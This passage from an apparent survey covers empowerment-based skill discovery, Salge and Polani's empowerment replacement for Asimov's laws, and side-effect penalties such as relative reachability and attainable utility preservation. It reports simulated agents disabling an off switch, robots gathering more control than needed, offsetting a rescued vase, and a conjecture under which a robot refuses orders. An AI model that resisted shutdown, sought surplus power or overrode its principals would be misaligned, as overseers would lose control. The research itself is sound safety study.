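DIAYN's runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The simulated ant learned to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. On two standard control problems, some of the skills solved the task although the agent had never seen the task's reward. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the best skill for each of three locomotion tasks and trained it further with the real reward. These policies learned faster than ones trained from scratch. The comparison leaves out the training used to learn the skills, on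 the assumption that only practice with a reward needs to be counted.

Archit Sharma and co-authors turned the prediction around in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019). Their method, DADS, has no network that guesses the skill. It trains a model q(s′ | s, z) to predict the next state from the present state and the skill. The objective is I(Z; S′ | S), and the reward is

r = log₂ q(s′ | s, z) − log₂ [average of q(s′ | s, z̃) over the skills z̃]

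If one skill leads to a next state with probability 0.9 and the only other skill leads there with probability 0.1, reaching that state under the first skill earns a reward of log₂ (0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. The agent can later use the model to plan, by predicting where a series of skills would take it. The average reward is not a guaranteed lower bound, because errors in the first term make it too low and errors in the second make it too high.

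### When skill information is empowerment

For a given starting state and a fixed set of learned skills, an agent's empowerment over those skills is the capacity of a channel whose input is the skill and whose output is a later state. The mutual information between the skill and the later state equals this empowerment if the agent draws its skills from the best possible distribution, and is otherwise a lower bound on it.

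Gregor and colleagues give the example of three skills, of which the first always leads to one state and the other two always lead to another. Drawing all three equally often, as DIAYN does, gives 0.918 bits instead of the maximum of 1. The loss disappears if the agent can retrain its skills. With four labels, it can assign two to the first skill and one to each of the others, so that a uniform draw again carries 1 bit. Ji and colleagues proved that a uniform distribution loses no information whenever the agent can relabel its skills freely.

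The empowerment of the state itself is the maximum over every possible set of skills. So we have

discriminator's estimate ≤ information the skills carry ≤ empowerment over the learned set ≤ empowerment of the state

DIAYN's I(Z; S) can fall further short, because its discriminator isn't given the agent's starting state. In a long corridor, the final position reveals almost nothing about whether the agent took one step left or one step right unless you know where it started.

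### Which skills the objective selects

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such skills prepare an agent for a task it doesn't know yet. They studied a region in which each point is one way of dividing time among the states. The region is a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners, and Ji and colleagues later identified its radius with empowerment. For every reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner corresponds to an optimal policy, and every corner is optimal for some reward.

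They proved that the skills that maximise I(S; Z) all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward function. The skills are also all equally far, in divergence, from their average, and the objective gives any policy nearer to that average a probability of zero. Barring coincidences in the geometry, the agent therefore learns at most as many different skills as there are states. A world with ten states and four actions can have up to 4¹⁰ corners, just over a million, but skill discovery will find at most ten of them, and any further skills are duplicates.

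An agent that learns skills by maximizing the information between its choices and their outcomes can miss useful ones. Suppose a room has three levers. The first leads to X with probability 0.9, the second leads to Y with probability 0.9, and both otherwise lead to Z. The third leads to X and Y with probability 0.4 each and to Z with probability 0.2. The agent gets the most information, 0.9 bits, by using the first two levers equally often. The third lever's outcome probabilities are too close to the average of the other two, so the agent never learns to pull it. But someone who wants Z should pull the third lever, because it doubles the chance of getting there.

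Eysenbach and colleagues did prove one kind of optimality. Suppose the agent starts from the average state distribution of its skills, an opponent picks the worst reward function for it, and the agent then moves to a new distribution. Its loss is the reward it still misses plus the divergence between its old and new distributions. No other starting point has a lower worst-case loss. The proof assumes that the agent can change its state distribution directly, but a real agent changes the weights of a network and has to explore to find out what the change does. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized", so the theorem gives little indication of how much DIAYN will help a robot.

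An agent might instead try its skills on the new task and keep the best. Ji and colleagues' lower bound on adaptation covers this case, but it doesn't rank starting states, as the two rooms show. If the reward of each end state is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best lever yields an average reward of 0.564 in room A and 0.592 in room B. Room B does better despite having only 0.663 bits of empowerment to room A's 1 bit, because its third end state makes up for its unreliable levers.

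### What skills ignore, and what they should not ignore

Skill discovery can ignore things the agent can't influence, which can be an advantage. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies how a discriminator encodes states. It proves that at least one optimal set of skills ignores every feature that neither responds to the agent nor affects anything that does. Other optimal sets may react to these features, so the full result also assumes that the agent prefers the simplest policy.

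They then added random noise to a maze, a simulated ant and camera images of a kitchen. The learned encodings varied at least about a thousand times more with the useful features than with the noise. An agent that learned tasks from these encodings earned substantially more reward than one that saw the raw, noisy states.

A state should also be encoded differently as a starting point than as a destination. A locked door and an open one may be equally easy to walk up to, so they are the same as destinations, but they offer very different futures as starting points. In a small example where two destinations had identical futures, forcing the discriminator to use one encoding for both purposes made the destinations indistinguishable, and the estimated empowerment fell from 1 bit to zero.

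But the objective also takes no account of whether a controllable thing matters. Once tiny movements are enough for the discriminator to tell the skills apart, as happened with one version of Ji and colleagues' ant, the agent gains little by learning anything harder. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) attributes the simple skills that earlier methods tended to produce to this lack of incentive. Its method rewards the agent for covering distance, and counts a change as longer if it is harder to achieve with the agent's current skills. The reward for a movement therefore shrinks as the agent masters it. In six simulated environments, the agents learned to move both themselves and objects. But the method would still give a high reward for a difficult, useless skill.

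### Training agents to go where they have options

DIAYN uses whatever options the agent has where it starts, but doesn't look for a better starting point. In each training episode of SEE, the algorithm from *Scaling Empowered Agents*, one policy seeks empowered states, and a second policy then carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the agent still learned meaningful skills, but the first policy no longer reliably found the middle of the ant's arena or the blocks in a building task. With joint training, the robot's gripper settled behind the blocks, and its skills then knocked them in different directions.

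The agent's behaviour was most varied in Craftax-Classic, where it trained for a billion steps. It gathered wood and saplings, made tools, and fought or dodged its enemies. Early in training, it also built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. The incentive to survive explains part of this behaviour, since a dead agent has no empowerment, but an agent rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting. Some of the agent's success must also come from the choice to count only control over its inventory, since many of the game's achievements consist of collecting or making things.

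Adding empowerment to a task's reward as a bonus causes other difficulties. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, points out that an agent must relearn the value of its states before it responds to a change in the size of the bonus, and that the bonus may leave it with a policy that doesn't serve the original task. Kobayashi instead leaves the reward unchanged and has the agent draw several candidate actions from its ordinary policy, tending to pick those with high estimated empowerment. A designer can then change how strongly the agent favors empowerment, with immediate effect. Kobayashi reports better results on complex simulated locomotion tasks.

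### Curiosity, and how people explore

The main alternative to empowerment as a motive is curiosity, which usually means rewarding the agent for observations it can't yet predict or for improving its predictions. Gregor and colleagues objected that an agent can often control its world without understanding it, and that trying to understand everything may distract it. Curious agents can also get stuck watching random noise.

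Skill discovery has the opposite weakness, because it can discourage exploration. A discriminator has no data on a state that no skill has reached before. With four skills, such a state gets a reward of about 0 bits, while a familiar one can get 2. According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), the reward term for using many different skills should compensate for this, but does not when neural networks estimate the rewards.

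Researchers have also looked for these motives in people. In 2023 Franziska Brändle and co-authors studied Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. According to *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), players preferred actions that would give them more possible actions later. This is closer to counting options than to measuring empowerment in bits. It also doesn't show that players valued the options for their own sake, since an item that combines with many others is useful to anyone who wants to get far in the game.

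Lidayan and colleagues gave 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 up to 20 minutes with Crafter, the game on which Craftax-Classic is based, without telling them what to aim for. They compared the players with agents that had trained for a million steps on a reward for novelty, a reward for visiting varied states, or the game's own achievements. For each player and agent, they computed three quantities:

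- the entropy of the states visited;
- the information gained, which is higher when the player tries things not tried before;
- the one-step empowerment of each state, estimated from what had happened to that player and added up over all states.

Adults explored best, and the agents needed more than a hundred times as many steps to reach similar scores. Among both adults and children, those with more entropy and more empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements, perhaps because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every button everywhere, even though most do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may guide exploration better early on, and that control may guide it better later.

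The link between empowerment and achievement partly results from how the study measured empowerment. It counted untried states and actions as having almost no empowerment, so a player's total tends to rise with each discovery of something that works, whatever the player's motive. None of the agents trained on empowerment, so the study can't show that doing so would have made them explore better. The agent trained to visit varied states ended up with less entropy than the other trained agents, which suggests that an agent's training reward may be a poor guide to how much of the rewarded quantity it achieves.

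The children may also have been pursuing particular goals. Lidayan and colleagues transcribed what players said to themselves, and ten children spoke enough to analyse. Children who stated a goal, such as wanting to get a tree, in a larger share of their remarks unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8.

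## Robot and human empowerment in place of the Three Laws of Robotics (2016–2026)

The agents described so far pursued their own empowerment. A robot that knows what a person can do and sense can also calculate that person's empowerment and act to increase it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should do this for the people around them. They wanted a general rule that would work in situations the designer hadn't foreseen, help a robot choose between several ways of doing the same job, and guide it when switching it off would be dangerous.

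### The trouble with laws in words

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 short story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov thought people want the same things from any tool: it should be safe, do what its user wants and not break.

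Salge and Polani shared these aims but doubted that a robot could apply the wording. It is hard to say which of a robot's sensor readings amount to "harm". Even a robot that understood language as well as a person would face ambiguity, since lawyers argue about what counts as harm and Asimov's own robots keep finding loopholes. The Second Law requires the most interpretation, because the robot has to understand any order anyone might give.

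Part of this argument has weakened since 2017, because language models can now apply rules written in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws among its hand-written constitutions for robots. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) has a language model check whether an answer complies with a four-law version. The laws are still ambiguous, because the model has to decide what counts as harm.

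According to *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, the researchers Murphy and Woods object that Asimov's laws make robots solely responsible for human safety. Their replacement laws begin by forbidding people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards. Replacing Asimov's words with a formula doesn't answer their objection.

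### Three channels for three laws

Salge and Polani use three versions of empowerment, which differ in whose actions enter the channel and whose sensors it ends at:

| quantity | from | to | stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| human empowerment | the person's actions | the person's sensors | First Law |
| human-to-robot transfer empowerment | the person's actions | the robot's sensors | Second Law |
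| robot empowerment | the robot's actions | the robot's sensors | Third Law |

The robot chooses its own actions so as to raise all three.

A dead or trapped person has no empowerment, so a robot that maximises human empowerment has a reason to prevent both. In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's way but could not hurt the robot. Her empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam so that she could pass, and low when it stood right beside her and got in her way. The robot had a reason to block the beam only when she was close enough to walk past the beam within the number of steps over which empowerment was calculated.

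Robot empowerment works as a drive for self-preservation, because a broken robot can do nothing. It can also make a robot avoid people. In another simulation, a safety device switched the robot off whenever a person came close, so the robot's empowerment was zero near the person and lower in places the person might soon approach. A better prediction of the person's movements was enough to raise the robot's empowerment in some of these places.

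Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay near the person. In a ring around her, at the distance where the safety device switched the robot off, she could stop the robot or leave it running by moving slightly. Her transfer empowerment was higher in this ring, where the robot's own empowerment also began to fall. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable, such as the robot's position, is a limited resource. They therefore prefer transfer empowerment from human to robot, since the opposite direction could encourage the robot to take control away from her.

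Transfer empowerment measures a weak form of obedience. If a person points left or right and the robot turns that way nine times in ten, transfer empowerment is 0.531 bits. If the robot always turns the opposite way, transfer empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and Polani accept that the robot's reaction needn't match the gesture, because a person can learn what a reliable robot will do and use her movements as commands. That might work for a few gestures, but obeying an order to fetch the blue folder requires much more.

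### A companion in a dungeon game

A year earlier, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had tried a similar combination in a simple dungeon game. A human player, a computer-controlled companion and some enemies take turns, and each can move one step, shoot or do nothing. For each of its possible actions, the companion predicts how the enemies and the player might respond. It then picks the action with the highest expected value of

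0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment

Each empowerment is calculated over two moves. Transfer empowerment here is measured from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the direction that Salge and Polani later advised against. Guckelsberger and his co-authors found the weights by experiment.

When an enemy was about to shoot the player dead, the companion killed the enemy as long as the player's empowerment had any positive weight. At first it ignored wounds, because a wounded character in this game moves and shoots as well as a healthy one and so loses no empowerment until it dies. Guckelsberger and his co-authors then made wounded characters' actions more likely to fail, and the companion began to protect the player from injury too.

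A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of a room when the player left through a narrow corridor, because the corridor has few places to move. The companion followed the player when the weight on transfer empowerment was at least 0.3, so the chosen weight was only just high enough.

The companion also tended to keep out of the player's line of fire, because it treated all the player's possible actions, including shooting the companion, as equally likely. The researchers fixed this with a "trust" rule that leaves out player actions likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero.

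In the hardest scenario, enemies threatened the companion and the player at once. The companion first escaped its own attacker, letting the player take a wound, then killed the player's attacker and finally its own. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. The companion therefore put the player's safety before its own, as the order of the First and Third Laws requires, when the player's life was at stake, but not when the player only risked a wound.

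The evidence consists of a few situations that the researchers built themselves, and they did not measure whether people liked playing with the companion. The QMUL Game AI Research Group (2020), summarising a thesis on this work, describes the evidence as "two qualitative, observational vignette studies", covering both companions and adversaries. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, created the adversaries by giving them the opposite aim to the companion's, which was to minimise the player's empowerment.

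### Empowerment when several agents act

When two agents affect the same thing, one agent's empowerment depends on what we assume about the other. Suppose a person has the lower switch of the staircase lamp, which is on when its switches differ, and a robot has the upper one, which she can't see:

| what the robot does with its switch | person's empowerment over the lamp |
|---|---|
| leaves it in a known position | 1 bit |
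| has it up nine times in ten, at random | 0.531 bits |
| sets it by tossing a coin | 0 |
| looks at her switch and copies its position | 0 |

A calculation that holds the robot's switch fixed gives 1 bit in every row. Averaging over the robot's random choices gives the right figure in the second and third rows. Calculating the last row requires a model of how the robot reacts to her. Seeing the upper switch first would restore her control if the robot tossed a coin, but not if it copied her.

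We also can't add up the empowerment of different agents. If we hold each agent's switch fixed while calculating the other's empowerment, each agent has 1 bit. But an agent that controlled both switches would also have only 1 bit, because the lamp has two states.

Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, used a different kind of transfer empowerment. Agents that train together often come to expect particular actions from their partners and fail when a partner changes. To keep agent j responsive to agent k, they measure how much k's action could reveal about j's next action:

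E(k → j) = max over k's policies of I(action of k now ; action of j at the next step)

Agent j's training reward is the task's reward plus this quantity, which is conditioned on the state. Since the formula uses what k could do rather than what k does, the agents can settle on a good routine without varying their actions. An earlier method, social influence, rewards the information that actually passes between their actions, so it can interfere with a settled routine.

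The number of pairs of agents grows with the square of the group's size, so for larger groups van der Heiden and colleagues instead used joint empowerment, the capacity from all the agents' actions together to the next state. They compared their methods with standard ones on three cooperative tasks: following another agent's messages, spreading out over different landmarks, and merging and overtaking in a car simulation. They report that agents trained with empowerment learned faster and succeeded more often.

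But a high score doesn't mean that an agent's reaction helps anyone. The robot that copies the person's switch has the highest possible transfer empowerment as van der Heiden and her co-authors define it, 1 bit, yet leaves her with no control over the lamp. They rely on the task's reward to pick out useful reactions, so their results support using empowerment alongside a goal rather than in place of one.

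When choosing an agent's next action, Shah and colleagues assume that the other agents do nothing, but when calculating its empowerment, they treat the others' actions as noise. An egoistic agent maximises its own empowerment, and an altruistic one maximises that of a chosen agent. Altruism differs from transfer empowerment because the altruistic agent isn't trying to gain influence over the chosen agent.

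When egoistic agents with weak motors controlled two linked pendulums, neither pendulum reached the top. When the right-hand agent became altruistic, the left-hand pendulum reached the top over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it couldn't have done so without help. A stronger helper widened the range further.

They also simulated a flock of 100 agents in which 99 altruists served one egoistic leader. The altruists all flew in the same direction, while the leader flew against them and its empowerment rose. The altruists gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. The simulation worked as designed, but the result would be worrying if the altruists were people's robots and the leader were the only person they had been told to serve.

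### Conflicts between the three quantities

Suppose a robot can hold a heavy door open for a person, which lets her reach four places instead of two and raises her empowerment from 1 bit to 2. While it holds the door, the robot can't do anything else, so its own empowerment is 0. If it let go, it could reach eight places, which is 3 bits. With the companion's weights, and no difference in transfer empowerment, holding the door scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and letting go scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so the robot lets go. A clumsier robot that could reach only four places would hold the door, because letting go would score 0.9. With fixed weights, a more capable robot can therefore be less helpful, because it gives up more empowerment by helping.

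Ranking the quantities in the order of the laws doesn't solve this. Nearly every action changes a person's empowerment at least slightly, so the robot would never consider the other two. Salge and Polani give the example of a robot that must either scratch one person or let all the robots on Earth be destroyed. Read strictly, the First Law forbids the scratch, even though losing every robot would harm people far more later.

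They suggest that human empowerment over a long enough horizon might be enough by itself. A robot that looked far ahead would keep itself working and respond to people, because both give people more options later. Asimov's Second and Third Laws would then be short-term substitutes for this calculation, and nobody would have to choose weights. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) proposes something similar within active inference. A robot that minimises harm to people would learn that disobedience causes harm and that it can't prevent harm once destroyed. Nobody is close to building such a robot beyond toy examples.

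Salge and Polani offer their suggestion as a conjecture, and none of their simulations tests it. Exact calculation also becomes impractical over long horizons. The conjecture would also make obedience conditional. If the robot's model predicted that following an order would reduce the person's options in the long run, the robot would have a reason to refuse, even if she understood and accepted the loss.

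### What the robot has to know

To calculate a person's empowerment, the robot has to recognise her and know what she can do and sense. Salge and Polani say this is not trivial, but they think a rough model of a person's body would work in many situations. Someone still has to decide which senses to include. Their laser simulation included only her position, so a painful injury that left her able to walk would not have lowered her empowerment. If the person and the robot could both sense everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be identical, and the distinction between protecting her and responding to her would disappear.

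A robot with a short horizon might protect a person from a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would also oppose anything that restricts her now for her later benefit. If it looked only ten minutes ahead, for example, it would have a reason to stop an anaesthetist. Salge and Polani compare such cases to environmental laws, which limit freedom now to prevent damage later. They consider their method best suited to avoiding immediate obstruction and interference.

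A robot that is uncertain about the results of an action treats its ignorance like noise, so unfamiliar situations seem to offer little control. A robot that is still learning might therefore avoid people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots may need a period of socialisation, as young animals do. By contrast, Jung and colleagues' rule drew their agent towards unfamiliar states.

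The method uses open-loop empowerment, so it can't represent a person and a robot who keep responding to each other. Yet much of the transfer empowerment in the simulations came from the robot's responses. Salge and Polani acknowledge this limitation and don't claim to have treated true multi-agent empowerment. They call their simulations proofs of principle and don't claim that the three quantities are a complete account of ethical behaviour.

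Their scenarios contain only one person. Heitzig and Potham object that the proposal has no way to combine the empowerment of several people and doesn't allow for people's limited rationality. If two people want opposite settings of the staircase lamp, the robot can give either of them 1 bit of empowerment by holding the other's switch still, but the proposal gives it no way to choose between them. If the robot added up everyone's bits, doubling one person's options from two to four would count the same as doubling another's from 1,000 to 2,000. Serving one person can also harm bystanders.

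Robot empowerment rewards more than survival. A robot in no danger can still increase its empowerment by getting the keys to more rooms, even if no one needs it to open them.

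## Penalising an AI system's own influence (2016–2026)

A designer who doesn't want a robot to collect keys could reverse the reward and penalise the robot for its influence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered this as one way to limit side effects. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way if that saves time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They also wanted to discourage a robot from getting into situations where it could do damage, for example by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics.

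Empowerment was an obvious quantity to penalise, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave reasons to doubt that it would work without changes. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how much that control matters. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most 1 bit. An agent that can make eight gestures has 3 bits if someone nearby writes down each one, even if the gestures affect nothing but the notebook. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

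A penalty on losing empowerment, relative to some baseline, would discourage an agent from smashing a vase. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that it would miss cases where the agent loses one option and gains another. If an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, the vase falls off the end and breaks, but the agent may have as much empowerment as before. They therefore compared how reachable particular states were, instead of comparing total empowerment in bits.

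### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that the agent takes to get from x to y. If γ is 1, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there. Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

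d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The agent maximises its task reward minus β·d, where β is the penalty weight and d includes only losses. An older penalty, unreachability, depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the two on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. The robot can push a box but can't pull it. Here is a grid of that kind, with walls all round:

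| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 | column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | open | robot | wall | wall |
| row 2 | open | box | open | open |
| row 3 | wall | open | open | open |
| row 4 | wall | wall | open | goal |

The shortest way to the goal takes five moves and begins by pushing the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. The robot can instead walk round to the left of the box and push it right, which takes seven moves.

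Each state of this grid consists of the positions of the robot and the box. If we ignore delays and let the robot carry on after reaching the goal, it can reach 60 states from the start. After pushing the box down into the corner, it can reach only 10, because the box can no longer move. After pushing the box right, it can reach 47. The 13 states it can no longer reach are the 10 with the box in the corner and the 3 with the box in its old place and the robot above or to the left of it.

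The penalties are therefore 50/60 = 0.83 for pushing down and 13/60 = 0.22 for pushing right. If each move has a reward of −1 and the robot receives the penalty once, it prefers the longer way when β is above about 3.2. Unreachability is 1 in both cases because the robot can't fully undo either push, so an unreachability penalty gives it no reason to take the longer way.

Relative reachability can also rank the two rooms. If someone in the corridor can enter only one of them, choosing room A means giving up three end states that she could have reached with probability 0.8 each, and choosing room B means giving up two that she could have reached with certainty. Averaged over the five end states, the penalty is 0.48 for room A and 0.40 for room B. An agent that minimises the penalty would choose room B, whereas one that seeks empowerment would choose room A.

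### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the robot's ability to pursue goals rather than its ability to reach states. They were concerned that a designer might write the wrong reward function and correct it only after the robot had destroyed something the right one needs. An action that changes the robot's ability to pursue many unrelated goals probably also changes its ability to pursue the intended goal.

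The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which needn't include the right one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the agent's attainable utility under auxiliary reward i once it takes action a in state s. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, gives the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ · [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ] / [ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing) ]

The numerator measures how much the action raises or lowers what the agent can attain, compared with doing nothing. The denominator makes the size of the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ sets how strong the penalty is.

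In the box puzzle, suppose there are six auxiliary rewards, one for each cell the box is in or can reach, and that delays don't matter. Pushing the box down leaves only one of the six attainable, so the penalty before weighting is 5/6. Pushing it right rules out only the corner, so the penalty is 1/6. Suppose also that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and that the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.67, the usual setting in Turner and colleagues' tests. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing, so the last move incurs the full penalty of 0.67 and leaves 0.33. The long route's total is 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.22. The short route's total is 0.33 − 0.56 = −0.23, which is worse than standing still.

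If λ is above 1, the penalty for the last move exceeds the reward for reaching the goal, and Turner and colleagues' agents never finished their tasks. They suggest that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour as the weight falls, as it does in the box puzzle, where the long way becomes worth taking when λ drops below 0.86.

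They also found that the auxiliary rewards needn't be meaningful. Five reward functions that assigned random numbers to the states were enough to produce good behaviour. This supports their guess that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, though the evidence comes only from grids with a few dozen cells.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the choice between states and goals. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but an agent penalised for any departure from it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a hungry customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. An agent with this penalty took the dish off the belt on its way to an unrelated goal.

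The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt, the baseline is a world where the vase breaks, and the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. So it collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

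The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. If the agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, it is penalised once and has nothing to gain by putting the vase back. However, if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so a one-step comparison misses the damage. To detect such delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action, and compare the two futures.

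Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes, 20 times for each combination of penalty and baseline. They scored the results from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi test, 0.98 on the vase and 0 on the box. With the starting-state baseline, it scored 0 on the sushi test under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties, worse than with no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, it did well on all three tests under both penalties. These are best-case results, because the researchers used the score itself to choose the penalty's weight, β, for each test. A designer wouldn't have that score for a side effect they hadn't foreseen.

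Turner and colleagues varied AUP's design on five similar grids:

| | crate in a corner | person in the way | off switch | rescued vase | pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, looking ahead | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
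| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, without looking ahead | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what an agent can attain. The agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch increases what it can attain compared with doing nothing, because it can attain nothing once it shuts down. A penalty on losses alone is therefore zero, and the agent disables the switch.

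Looking only one step ahead also hides the effect of disabling the switch. If the single auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down.

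Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with goals.

### Future tasks and larger worlds

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar rule from the assumption that people will want the agent to do something else afterwards. Besides its task reward, the agent earns

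β · D(s) · Σ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each possible state is equally likely to be the goal of the future task.

By itself, this reward makes the agent interfere. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent has a reason to take it away, because a future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy so far. The real agent earns credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it, and the credit is discounted by γ for each step the slower agent needs. In the reference agent's world the person has eaten the food, so saving it earns the real agent nothing. The researchers proved that following the baseline policy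 always maximises this extra reward in a deterministic world, where the reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In their gridworld tests, this version avoided both side effects and interference, while a reward for reversibility failed when the task itself required an irreversible step.

They also found a fault in the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The robot is penalised for this predicted effect when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

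Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted, the same baseline that had made the 2018 agent put the vase back on the belt. An agent should undo its effects in the door example, but not after rescuing the vase. The 2018 agents did leave the rescued vase off the belt when the penalty counted only losses and ignored delays, because the rescue then incurred no penalty.

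Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so a penalty measured from that outcome wouldn't discourage an agent at the wheel from spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

SafeLife tested side effects in larger and less predictable worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) scored agents on task performance and side effects. Its first agents did well at the task but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then trained agents with AUP. It used a single auxiliary reward, because learning attainable utilities for random rewards over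 everything the agent saw would have taken too much data. In one comparison from the same starting state, the AUP agent preserved green cells on its way.

Turner (2022) concluded in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP scales beyond small grids with little overhead and without hurting task performance. He also stated that the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

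### Penalising power between agents

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) measures how vulnerable an agent is to its partners. It defines agent j's power over agent i as how much i's expected return would fall if j spent one step taking the action worst for i. Like Dahl's M, this is a difference between the results of two courses of action, so j has no power over i if all of j's actions hurt i equally.

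Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times its partners' power over it. For example, one action might give a reward of 3 but let the partner reduce it to 0, while another always gives 2. The first scores 3 − 3λ and the second scores 2, so the agent prefers the second when λ is above 1/3.

The penalty has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, an agent whose partner had just failed would have no reason left for caution and might rely on that partner even more. Li and Dennis showed that the penalty is equivalent to a small chance that a partner turns hostile for one step, and used this to prove that there is always a set of policies in which every agent makes its best trade-off.

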